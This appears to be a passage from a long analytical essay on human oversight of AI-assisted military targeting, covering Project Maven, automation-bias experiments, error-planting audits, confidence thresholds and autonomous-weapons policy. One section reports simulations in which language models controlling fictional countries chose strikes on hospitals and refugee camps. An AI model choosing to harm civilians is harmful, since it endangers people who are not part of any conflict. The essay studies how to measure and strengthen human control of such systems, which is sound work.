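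Most of this comes from anonymous officials, and the full findings are still secret. Associated Press (2026) noted in July that more than 120 days had passed without a final accounting. By mid-October, sources were telling Bloomberg that the Pentagon planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, while the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. A UN-backed mission has found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime (Hindustan Times, *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*), but this finding is about the attack rather than Maven's part in it.

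### Testing which options a model prefers

Researchers who cannot inspect a classified targeting system can still test public language models in invented crises. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulations, 30 with each of three models. In each simulation, one model controlled all six fictional countries in a 14-turn aerial conflict set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

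On each turn, the model could choose three actions per country from a list of 30. Fifteen were diplomatic, cyber or other measures short of a strike, and 15 were strikes: five on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on purely civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Drinkall gave each dual-use or civilian strike a casualty value by averaging the casualties from three historical attacks. A strike on a bridge had a value of 5, and a strike on a hospital had a value of 210.

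| Model | Simulations with any civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation (95% interval) | Dual-use strikes per simulation | Average casualty value, turns 1–4 | Average casualty value, turns 10–14 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 (2.03 to 4.91) | 17.43 | 24.88 | 37.41 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 (0.41 to 2.59) | 16.83 | 13.44 | 22.04 |
| Gemini-2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 (0.11 to 1.69) | 14.77 | 12.47 | 23.32 |

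All three models attacked civilian targets in some simulations, and the average casualty value of their strikes rose as the crises went on. The only statistically reliable difference in the number of civilian strikes was between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5. The dual-use figures did not differ reliably between models. The region made little difference to civilian strikes.

The civilian strikes were also a small share of the models' actions. Six countries taking three actions on each of 14 turns make 252 actions, so LLaMA-3.1's 3.47 civilian strikes come to about 1.4 per cent. Even one strike would be serious if it hit a hospital, and a short trial could easily miss behaviour this rare.

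Drinkall acknowledges the study's limits. Half of the 30 available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression, and the casualty values are rough. There was no human comparison group, so we cannot tell whether officers given the same list would have done better. The models played whole countries, and nobody reviewed their choices. GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.1 date from 2024 and Gemini-2.5 from 2025. Their makers have since released newer models, and none of the three is the one reported to be in Maven. The percentages should not be applied to current systems.

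The more durable result is that different models proposed different options in identical situations. If a headquarters used one of them to draft its options, the commander's list would depend partly on which company supplied the model. A commander who rejected every unlawful option would still be choosing from the remaining ones that model had proposed.

### Human staffs filter too

Commanders never see all the evidence, because analysts discard reports, staff officers reduce a dozen ideas to three, and people soften doubts as they pass a message upwards. On the *Vincennes*, the crew replaced a correct altitude with a false one by word of mouth. In the Pentagon's data, the analysts who outperformed Maven still misidentified 16 per cent of objects. Anyone who objects to machine interpretation has to compare it with these human errors and omissions rather than with a commander who sees everything.

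Software may also widen the choice. In the Air Force's DASH experiments, machines produced far more options than people did, including some that a tired staff might never have considered. Johnson himself accepts that AI could help intelligence work by highlighting unexpected patterns. War on the Rocks goes further and proposes making AI a permanent critic inside the targeting process, where it would test each recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. It could also find relevant precedents or warn that a strike would offend an ally.

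Checking for protected sites is an obvious use of software. After Minab, Palantir added tools to Maven that re-examine the underlying intelligence for anything that would disqualify a target. A person familiar with the tools told Bloomberg that they had already identified some anomalies, but this is one anonymous claim with no published figures. The tools also cannot find a note in a database they cannot reach. Even so, comparing thousands of old target records with recent imagery is tedious, and people had failed to do it for years in this case. Software could do it without waiting for a reviewer to become suspicious.

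There are still reasons to treat the two kinds of filter differently. A commander can ask an analyst what they left out and why, though the analyst may not remember. Four analysts may also make four different mistakes, whereas one program repeats the same mistake across all 60 nominations. War on the Rocks cites a US review of a mistaken strike in Kabul in 2021, which reconstructed what the analysts saw and assumed. It warns that a system which nominates targets in a way nobody can trace would prevent that kind of learning, and that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved.

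Software can keep a complete record of what it discarded, which people almost never do, so its omissions can be measured. The nomination cell could take a random sample of past nominations and have experienced reviewers compare each display with everything the software held and with other databases, counting the cases in which a missing fact would have changed the decision. If they checked 300 nominations and found no such cases, they could divide 3 by the number checked, a standard statistical rule, and conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate was below about 1 per cent. At 60 nominations an hour, even a 1 per cent rate would mean a decision distorted by a missing fact roughly every 100 minutes, so the cell would still need to decide whether that was acceptable.

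## Testing whether human approval corrects the machine

An audit of missing facts shows whether reviewers had the information to catch an error, but not whether they catch any. For that, people usually cite the override rate, the share of all the machine's recommendations that reviewers reject, because it is easy to read from the logs. But a careful cell and a careless one can have the same override rate.

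Suppose two nomination cells each review 1,000 targets and reject 30. Cell B has better software than Cell A, and its reviewers do better too.

| | Cell A | Cell B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong nominations | 100 | 25 |
| Wrong nominations rejected | 20 | 24 |
| Correct nominations rejected | 10 | 6 |
| Override rate | 3% | 3% |
| Catch rate | 20% | 96% |
| Errors passed to the firing crew | 80 | 1 |

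The catch rate is the share of wrong nominations that reviewers reject. Cell A's reviewers contribute something, since 20 of the 30 nominations they reject are wrong, whereas only about 3 of 30 chosen at random would be. But 80 of the 970 targets they approve are wrong, or 8.2 per cent, which is not much better than the 10 per cent error rate of the software alone.

The override rate is more useful if the cell also knows how often its software is wrong. If the software makes 100 wrong nominations and reviewers reject only 30, at least 70 errors got through. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write and test software, recommends comparing the two rates and argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero is not reviewing. Even 100 rejections wouldn't show that the review works, because the rejected nominations might all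 have been correct.

Real-world figures are harder to interpret. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, cite a finding that officials in Catalonia disagree with RisCanvi, software that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending, only 3.2 per cent of the time. Only about 18 per cent of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. The officials may well be rubber-stamping its ratings, but the 3.2 per cent covers all ratings while the 18 per cent covers only the high ones, and a high-risk rating doesn't mean that every such prisoner is expected to reoffend.

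A more basic problem with the catch rate is that nobody in a real cell can fill in the first row of the table. A strike may destroy the evidence of what the vehicle was, and a vehicle that reviewers spare drives away. If investigators look only at targets the crew attacked, they may find errors that reviewers approved but will never find correct nominations that reviewers rejected. A cell can give a random sample of approved and rejected nominations to a separate team with more time and other sources. But if that team relies on the same outdated record as the staff who planned the Minab strike, it will repeat their mistake.

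*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025), which concerns the European Union's AI Act, contrasts checklists with studies that observe whether overseers detect and override wrong outputs. Both cells would pass a checklist that required a human to approve every target. Auditors may still be tempted to use one, because the studies are expensive and need people who know how to run experiments.

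### Planting errors

When the truth about real nominations is unknown, the organisers can plant nominations that they know to be wrong. For example, they might take old footage of a vehicle that a patrol later confirmed was a civilian lorry, label it a launcher and put it in the queue. The catch rate is the share of planted nominations that reviewers reject. If a reviewer approves one, the system has to stop it before it reaches the firing crew.

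Airports already test their screeners this way. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray of a traveller's bag. Screeners who spot it learn at once that it was a test. Many countries require the system, and screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take remedial training.

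A small number of planted errors gives only a rough estimate of how many errors reviewers catch. If they catch 18 out of 20, the measured catch rate is 90 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 70 to 97 per cent. Catching 180 out of 200 narrows the range to about 85 to 93 per cent. If the cell plants 3 errors among each hour's 60 nominations, it needs nearly 7 hours to plant 20 and 67 hours to plant 200.

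Reviewers could also score 100 per cent by rejecting everything, so the test needs some planted items that are correct. Baggage-screening studies such as *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* count four outcomes for this reason: the screener finds a threat, misses a threat, stops a harmless bag or clears a harmless bag.

Planted errors also have to look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, note that the threats projected into X-ray images sometimes look unrealistic because of visual artefacts or implausible scenarios. Reviewers who learn to recognise planted errors could do well on the test and still miss genuine ones.

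Planted errors can also change how people search. People miss more targets when targets are rare, which is a problem for anyone checking software that rarely makes mistakes. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a T among Ls, with a T in one display out of ten. Adding 50 displays with feedback, half or all of which contained a T, helped the students find the Ts in the ordinary displays, with almost no extra false alarms. When a later experiment used two targets, T and O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the added displays. A cell that plants only mislabelled lorries may therefore get better at catching those but no better at noticing that a barracks has become a school. If planting errors makes people more alert, a catch rate from a one-week inspection will probably overstate how they perform the rest of the year, so it makes more sense to plant errors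 all the time.

### Recording a judgement before the machine's

When a reviewer approves a target, the log entry is the same whether the reviewer reached the software's conclusion independently or simply accepted its label. To tell which happened, the cell can ask reviewers to record their own answer before they see the machine's. If the truth is known, as it is for a planted test case, comparing the reviewer's first answer with the final decision also shows whether the machine's advice made the reviewer more or less accurate.

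This is awkward to arrange in the nomination cell, because reviewers know that the software has flagged every vehicle in the queue. The queue would have to include some of the 540 vehicles that the software passed over, with no labels to distinguish them, and reviewers would have to spend time on these too.

Agudo and colleagues used an invented court to test whether the order of judgement matters. They gave 150 people in Spain three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements pointing clearly or fairly clearly towards guilt or innocence. A supposed AI system gave the right assessment in two cases and the wrong one in the third. Half the participants judged each case before seeing the assessment, and the other half saw it first. Both groups also had to confirm or modify the AI's assessment. The table gives the share who answered correctly.

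| Answer | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own judgement, AI wrong | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Confirming or modifying the AI's assessment, AI wrong | 43.2% | 34.2% |
| Own judgement, AI right (correct in both cases) | 35.1% | 63.2% |

Participants who judged first lost most of the large advantage shown in the top row once they saw the AI's wrong assessment. The remaining difference, between 43.2 and 34.2 per cent, could easily be chance. Few people in either group adopted the AI's wrong answer outright (25 of the 150), but many of the others moved to "medium probability of guilt", which was also wrong. When the AI was right, the people who saw its assessment first did much better.

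In a second experiment, 260 people rated guilt from 0 to 100 across nine cases. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who judged before seeing the AI's assessment gave an average score of 18.1, against 28.2 for those who had already seen it. These scores again come from judgements people made with the AI off the screen.

Other results are more encouraging. Agudo and colleagues describe a study by Green and Chen in which people estimating whether defendants would miss court or be rearrested were most accurate when they judged both before and after seeing an algorithm's score. In another, by Buçinca and colleagues, people choosing healthier meals followed wrong advice less often if they had made their own choice first. So recording a judgement first is a good way to find out what reviewers think, but the evidence is mixed on whether it improves their final decision.

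Even the first answer may not be independent. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports experiments in which people who had worked with biased software kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. A reviewer who has used the nomination software for six months may have learned to identify launchers the way it does. It would help to have people who have never used the software judge some of the cases.

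### Asking for reasons when people approve

Many systems prompt for a reason only when somebody refuses a target. This makes approval the easier choice for a tired reviewer and leaves the auditor with no recorded reasons for the targets the crew attacked. Prompting for a reason for approvals too removes the difference.

But it won't reliably reveal deference. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied 62 US military cadets who had worked for three months with an adviser, a robot for 41 of them and a person for the rest. The cadets then considered a fictional war in which they could sacrifice soldiers to save civilians, sacrifice civilians to save soldiers, or choose a mixture. The adviser recommended sacrificing all the civilians because this would minimise total deaths. Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their answer, and the proportion was almost identical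 for robot and human advisers. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed again.

Yet cadets wrote that they were just following the adviser in no more than 8 per cent of the explanations at either point. They mostly cited the number of deaths, the innocence of civilians or a soldier's duty. There was no right answer, so changing an answer was not a mistake. The study also had no group that received no advice, so we can't tell how many cadets would have changed their answers simply because someone asked again. But an auditor reading only the explanations would have badly underestimated the adviser's influence.

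Reasons are more useful if an auditor can check them. "Confirmed military" could apply to any target, but with "launch rail visible in the 14:10 footage", the auditor knows which footage to check. If the rail isn't there, or the log shows that the reviewer never opened the footage, the approval was a formality.

Tracking what happens after a refusal is also useful. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) suggests looking at the quality of overrides, how often reviewers escalate cases, reports of near misses, and whether reviewers were able to change the outcome. If a reviewer rejects a building at noon, but the software nominates it again at one o'clock and a colleague approves it, the noon rejection still counts towards the catch rate.

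### How often people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should prompt doubt. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) examined lethal decisions in a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with an enemy or civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which it had carried. A robot gave a randomly generated assessment, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

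When the robot disagreed, 135 people in a laboratory reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time, and 423 people online did so 67.3 per cent of the time. After the robot's disagreement, accuracy fell from an initial 72.1 per cent to 53.8 per cent in the laboratory, and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent online. Participants reversed their decisions about killing at similar rates, although the robot had introduced itself as fallible.

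These participants couldn't look at the symbol again, and nobody had told them that the robot was guessing. Those who deferred to it had also been less confident at first (in the laboratory, 49 per cent against 66 per cent for those who kept their answer). It isn't foolish to listen to a second opinion when you are unsure and have nothing to check. The experiment shows how readily people defer when they are uncertain, which is a little different from ignoring evidence in front of them.

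In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to look at its wings and tail, which were partly or wholly obscured. After answering, they received advice from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could then change their answers. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

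People with the least background in AI switched their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as too little trust, then too much, then roughly the right amount. But the switching rate has the same defect as the override rate, because it mixes people who accepted a good correction with people who abandoned a right answer. Better support for their interpretation is that, among participants who had done badly during practice, use of the algorithm's advice became more accurate as background in AI increased, from around 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent.

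In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) distinguished good switches from bad ones. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with the 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted errors only in the easier rounds, where people could check the aircraft against a guide.

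The cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 20 of 516 trials (3.9 per cent), and the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 per cent). Those totals include trials in which the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for other differences, the rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

These figures would be higher if they counted only cases where the person and the AI disagreed. The task has only two answers, so wrong advice contradicts only people whose first answer was right. In practice rounds the cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and the public 52 per cent. If their first answers were about as accurate in the test itself, the cadets gave way in roughly 11 per cent of disagreements with a wrong AI, and the public in roughly 35 per cent. The public's rate is still well below the 58 and 67 per cent in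 the drone simulation. Being able to check the aircraft against a guide may explain much of the gap, although the two tasks also differ in other ways.

### Rejecting good advice

Reviewers can also fail by distrusting software that is right, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Suppose Cell B's reviewers rejected 300 nominations, including all 25 wrong ones. Their catch rate would be 100 per cent, but they would also have rejected 275 of the 975 correct nominations. If those were launchers firing on a town, the rejections would leave people there under fire. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) includes the risks introduced by human intervention among those that oversight has to reduce, along with the risks from the AI.

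Kahn and colleagues report almost identical aversion among cadets (44.4 per cent) and the public (45.1 per cent), and conclude that both groups reject correct advice more often than they accept wrong advice. The cadets' results make that conclusion doubtful. Their 44.4 per cent represents 229 of 516 trials. About 258 of the 516 should have contained correct advice, and at 77 per cent accuracy the cadets would already have had the right answer in about 200 of those. They could therefore have rejected a needed correction in only about 60 trials. The 229 seem to include many trials in which a cadet was already right, the AI agreed and the cadet kept the answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

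They also cite the USS *Vincennes* as a case of algorithm aversion, but its captain never saw the aircraft's correct altitude, so he could not have distrusted it.

The court experiment is better evidence of what people lose without good advice, since those who had not yet seen the AI's correct assessments did much worse than those who had. A reviewer in the cell, free from all machine influence, may be wrong more often.

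### Training, design and conditions under fire

The West Point result is the most hopeful for armed forces, but it doesn't show that training caused the difference. The cadets were better at the task, knew more about AI and took the survey in 2025, whereas the public took it in 2022. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, AI background, sex and age. AI background made no clear difference in that analysis, which is hard to reconcile with the nine-country curve. The cadets' advantage may come from their military education, West Point's selection of students, or three more years of using chatbots. Promisingly, the cadets switched nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one still in testing, while the comparison group hardly distinguished between them.

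Professional experience does not guarantee that people will correct a machine's errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study in which dermatologists became less accurate after seeing a wrong answer from an AI. It also cites research on judges in Kentucky, who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but later drifted back towards their old habits, which suggests that long use can weaken a machine's influence as well as strengthen it.

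Warning people about AI error has modest effects on its own. In one experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified images by their proportions of dark and light cells, using software that was wrong about one kind of image. Warned participants made errors on 32 per cent of these images and unwarned participants on 35 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for people working without the software. The warning had a larger effect after the software was removed, when the error rate was 15 per cent for the warned group and 24 per cent for the unwarned group.

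The machine's appearance mattered even less in the drone simulation. Participants gave way to a humanlike robot in 67.9 per cent of disagreements and to a plain machine that replied by text box in 65.1 per cent. Designers would probably achieve more by showing the original footage beside the label than by making the software seem less human.

These experiments don't closely reproduce the conditions of a crew under fire. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises most controlled studies of oversight for using artificial tasks and indirect measures, and Holbrook and colleagues say their own task bears no resemblance to military procedure. The participants in these experiments worked alone, briefly and in safety. A crew works together for months, and its members may correct one another or, as on the *Vincennes*, repeat one another's mistakes. The aircraft experiments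 also tested only whether people follow a wrong recommendation, not whether they notice a danger when the machine raises no alarm.

The advice in the aircraft and drone experiments was also wrong about half the time, far more often than any software an army would knowingly use. The results could be too pessimistic, since real crews have better reason to trust their machines, or too optimistic, since people get worse at finding errors as errors become rare. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that found more automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

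A unit can learn more about whether its own reviewers catch the machine's mistakes by planting errors in exercises that use the software, screens and team it would take to war. It can also repeat the test when people are tired and short of time. It should also measure how well reviewers do the task without the software, because someone who can't identify a launcher unaided is unlikely to notice when the software misidentifies one.

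The results should be read alongside the software's error rate. Suppose an update cuts that rate from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, and the reviewers relax so much that the share of errors they catch falls from 80 per cent to 20 per cent. Out of 1,000 nominations, the number of errors reaching the crew would still fall from 20 to 8. But if bad weather or an enemy's decoys then raised the software's error rate back to 10 per cent, and the reviewers still caught only 20 per cent of errors, 80 would reach the crew.

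## Finding the judgements made before the cycle runs

Even reviewers who catch every planted error apply categories and limits that other people chose. Those choices appear as inputs at the edge of the map of the nomination cell. If the cell moves to automatic firing, those choices will be the only human judgement left in it, so an analyst needs to establish who made each one and when.

### Who chose what, and where to find the record

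Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* treats human control as a series of judgements made throughout a weapon's life. Developers choose the learning technique, the training data and what the operator's screen displays. Commanders decide whether to use the system, and limit where, when and against what it may operate. Operators guide the system, watch it, and stop it if necessary. The article argues that a commander's limits can matter more than a last-minute intervention, and that operators in some ways have the least control.

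The table applies this approach to the nomination cell. Its last column lists what an investigator could reasonably ask for, and is not an official checklist.

| Earlier choice | Who makes it | What it settles | Record to request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Design | Engineers, and the officials who write the requirement | What reviewers see, and what the software does when it runs short of candidates | Design decisions with reasons and names |
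| Training data | Data scientists, and whoever labels the images | What counts as looking like a launcher | Sources and dates of the images, labelling instructions, known gaps |
| Testing | Test staff, and the official who accepts the results | Which error rate is tolerable, and in what conditions | Test report for the version in use, and any waiver |
| Rules of engagement | Political leaders and senior commanders, with legal advice | When the crew may fire at all | The rules in force that day, with amendments |
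| Target categories | Commanders, whose list engineers turn into software classes | Whether "launcher" includes an empty one | The approved list and the matching software classes |
| Confidence threshold | The commander, or an engineer who left a default in place | How heavily a wrongful strike counts | Every value used, who changed it, when and why |
| Limits of area, time and number of attacks | The commander | How far one decision extends | The order, with coordinates, start and end times, and a maximum |

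Target categories need particular care because two groups of people define them. A commander might approve attacks on rocket launchers, while a contractor has labelled launchers and their supply lorries as one class in the training images. The software would then nominate supply lorries with high confidence, and testers using the same labels would count those nominations as correct. The commander's list and the contractor's instructions could each look sensible alone, so an investigator has to compare them.

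Some of these records should already exist. The main US policy, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before its development and deployment unless an exemption applies, according to the US Department of War. The deputy secretary can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need", Breaking Defense reports. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, listed in the AGORA database of AI laws, covers notification of such waivers, so a waiver should produce a notice. Outsiders may never see that notice. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as largely unforthcoming about how it applies the directive to specific weapons.

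The directive is also under revision. In June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to Senator Ruben Gallego's office. In a letter to the defense secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would reduce the risks of any revision that shortened testing or limited human judgement. An investigator needs the edition that applied when officials approved the weapon, which may differ from the one in force on the day of a strike.

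The nomination cell might never trigger a senior review, because people approve its targets and fire the weapons. Its training data could then miss the scrutiny that an armed robot's would receive. A narrower Pentagon instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, covers AI that helps programmers write code. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. The same items could serve as a minimum record for the nomination software, and would let an investigator work out which version was running in March.

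Diplomats have been negotiating limits on the decisions that the table assigns to commanders. An expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty, has drafted elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. Its December 2025 draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), includes limits on the types of target, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements. A later version adds that only a human can change the system's target and mission parameters, according to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to its chair's remarks in a United Nations meeting transcript (2026). In November, governments agreed to spend two years developing an instrument but did not agree that it would be binding, according to Anews' *UN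 sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The elements create no new duties for now, but they give investigators a useful list of questions.

### From recognising to predicting

White (2026), of the US Army War College, argues that armed forces are gradually moving the human decision out of the cycle and into choices made before it runs. He describes three stages of this shift.

In recognise-decide-act, software merges observing and orienting and presents the result as a single picture, and a person decides how to respond. White's examples include Project Maven's tools and the F-35 fighter, which combines radar, camera and data-link information on the pilot's visor.

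In anticipate-decide-act, software forecasts several things that might happen next, and a person still decides. White cites systems that use an enemy's past movements and supply routes, along with the terrain, to predict days ahead where the enemy will set up defences.

In predict-act, the software calculates a single best outcome with a confidence score, and the system acts if the score passes a preset level. White points out that confidence scores are not new, since weather models have them too. The automatic trigger is new. A person sets the conditions for action beforehand and no longer decides whether to act in the particular case.

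White finds predict-act already at work in air defence, in Aegis, the Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome, where tracking software predicts the position of a fast-moving threat and fires at it automatically. The claim about automatic firing is too broad for Aegis, which has a semiautomatic mode in which a human decides whether to fire. White's other example is the small attack drones in Ukraine that complete the last part of an attack by themselves when jammed. If a pilot has already picked out the vehicle, the human judgement was about that vehicle and came only moments earlier, whereas a preset threshold on an air-defence system may be months old and refer to no particular object. Both cases fit "predict-act", so you can't tell from the label alone how far back to look for the human judgement.

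White worries that an enemy could feed false signals to such systems, and that models trained on past data will miss something unprecedented. He also fears that two automated forces could trigger each other. He compares this to the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, when, by his account, competing trading programs erased roughly a trillion dollars of market value within minutes.

White proposes several safeguards. Networks should have circuit-breakers and filters that warn commanders of possible deception, and the automatic response to uncertainty should be a defensive or standby posture. Commanders should set the required confidence themselves, near certainty in an unclear crisis and lower in fast defensive fighting. Specialist teams should try to fool the system before an enemy does. At random intervals, staff should have to reconstruct by hand the reasoning behind a machine's plan. White reports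 no trials of these measures. Reconstructing the reasoning by hand resembles planting errors among a reviewer's nominations, and a unit could test it in much the same way.

A reader commenting below White's article objects that White treats orientation as the second step of a sequence, which software can merge with the first, although in Boyd's full diagram orientation influences every stage. The fused picture on a pilot's visor is therefore closer to well-edited observation, and a force that mistakes it for orientation may fail to question its own assumptions.

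The commenter makes a similar point about the psychologist Gary Klein, whose research White cites to explain how experienced leaders recognise a pattern and respond without comparing options. On the commenter's reading, Klein's experts also notice when something expected is missing, imagine how an action might fail, and work out what is causing what. Software that classifies patterns may do only the recognising.

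The objection is sound, and it makes White's scheme more useful to an investigator. White would ask who set the threshold. The commenter adds that the score depends on earlier choices about data, labels and how the enemy will behave. Even with a threshold of 99 per cent, the software would still nominate the supply lorries. Most of White's safeguards apply to the software's output, so they would probably miss this error unless the team trying to fool the system also questioned its labels.

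### What a confidence threshold decides

White tells commanders to choose a confidence level but gives no method for choosing one. The two commanders who weighed the same photograph differently already had a method. They would strike only if the probability that the target was valid exceeded k/(k + 1), where k is how many times as bad a wrongful strike is as a missed valid target. If k is 19, the threshold is 95 per cent. At that level, striking and holding fire do the same expected harm, because 0.05 × 19 = 0.95 × 1.

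An investigator can also work backwards from the threshold to the ratio. A threshold of t implies that k = t/(1 − t), so 95 per cent implies a ratio of 19 and 99 per cent a ratio of 99. Moving a slider only four points, from 95 to 99, therefore makes a wrongful strike count more than five times as heavily. An engineer who leaves the setting at 90 because it is a round number has also chosen a ratio, probably without the authority to do so. The record should therefore state the threshold and explain why it was chosen.

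All of this assumes that the software's confidence is accurate. If it is, about 50 of every 1,000 targets scored at exactly 95 per cent are not valid. Striking all 1,000 does 50 × 19 = 950 units of harm, and holding fire also does 950, because the two harms are equal at the threshold. If only 80 per cent of the targets are valid, 200 are not, so striking does 3,800 units of harm and holding fire does 800. A commander who believed the choice was evenly balanced would then do nearly five times as much harm by striking as by holding fire.

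Testers can check this by collecting cases that the software scored at about 95 per cent and counting how many were valid. They need to repeat the check for each kind of terrain and weather, and against decoys, because software that is accurate in open desert may give scores that are too high in a town. The test report should give these results separately, since a good average could hide a bad result in the place where the force will fight.

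The formula also leaves out the option of waiting. If another ten minutes of watching would settle the question at little risk, a commander should wait even at 97 per cent. White's standby default allows for this, but somebody still has to decide beforehand how long the system may wait.

### Can judgement in advance replace judgement of the case?

The Asser Institute's *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* explains that people who want meaningful human control disagree about whether it should apply to the weapon as a whole, to its critical functions of selecting and engaging targets, or to each individual attack. A carefully chosen threshold might satisfy someone who holds either of the first two views, but it can't satisfy someone who wants a person to consider each attack.

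Supporters of making judgements in advance can point to existing practice. The C-RAM gun works this way, and armed forces rely on standing rules for people as well as machines. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey told the expert group that references to human judgement should not be read as requiring constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

Planners also have advantages that a crew under fire lacks. They can consult a lawyer, compare alternatives and wait overnight before deciding. The captain of the *Vincennes* was fighting a gun battle and had been told a false altitude. In the target file for the headquarters in Tripoli, whoever wrote "Night time attack only" judged better than the reviewer who approved the noon strike without seeing those words.

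But planning can also build a mistake into the system. Planners work under less pressure than operators, but this helps little if they plan for the wrong place. The Patriot crew who fired on the Tornado had about a minute to discover that the computer's criteria for identifying missiles, which were set for threats worldwide, did not suit Iraq.

Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) points out that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where. That person cannot weigh a harm that depends on those facts. Suppose the threshold is 95 per cent and the software has a well-calibrated confidence of 97 per cent that a vehicle is a launcher. With k at 19, the expected harm of striking is 0.03 × 19 = 0.57, against 0.97 for holding fire, so the system fires. If a family is sheltering beside the vehicle,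 the strike will hurt them whether or not it is a launcher. Striking becomes the worse choice if that harm counts for more than 0.4 of a missed launcher. The confidence score is still 97 per cent, because it measures only how likely the vehicle is to be a launcher.

A programmer could and should add a rule about people nearby, but each new rule covers only a kind of case that somebody foresaw. This one would help with a family the sensors can detect, but not with a family in a cellar or a ceasefire that began an hour ago.

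Limits on area and time reduce the problem by keeping the judgement close to the events it governs. Suppose a commander has checked a valley and found it empty, and there is a 2 per cent chance that civilians enter in any hour, independent of other hours. The chance that somebody has entered is about 1 per cent after half an hour, 38 per cent after a day and 97 per cent after a week. Authorising attacks there for 30 minutes therefore comes close to judging the actual cases, but authorising them for a week is mostly guessing. A limit on the number of attacks also helps, because it restricts how many times a bad rule can repeat its error.

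How long a judgement stays valid also depends on the kind of target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, and to ban those that target people directly. A tank is military by nature, so a judgement that it is a military objective stays valid for longer than the same judgement about a house, which is a military objective only while somebody is using it as one. But a commander still can't tell from that judgement who is standing next to the tank.

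GIGA, a German research institute, argues that legal review before deployment is meaningless because machine-learning systems evolve unpredictably in use. That would be true of a system that kept learning in the field, but a force can freeze the model, and test and review it again before each update. The frozen model still needs an expiry date because its surroundings will go on changing.

Judgement made in advance is a fair substitute for judging each case as it arises when the cases hardly differ in any way that matters, as with mortar rounds falling on a base. It works poorly when the main question is who else is there, as it is for most of the nomination cell's targets. A threshold could reasonably determine which of those targets a reviewer sees first, but not which of them the crew attacks.

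### Meaningful human command

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose that humans normally direct military machines by making judgements in advance. They argue that meaningful human control demands too much supervision. An enemy can jam the link between operator and machine, and waiting for the operator gives up the speed that made the machine attractive. They prefer mission command, in which a commander states the mission's purpose, the desired result and the acceptable risk, and leaves subordinates, which in this proposal may be machines, to work out how to achieve it.

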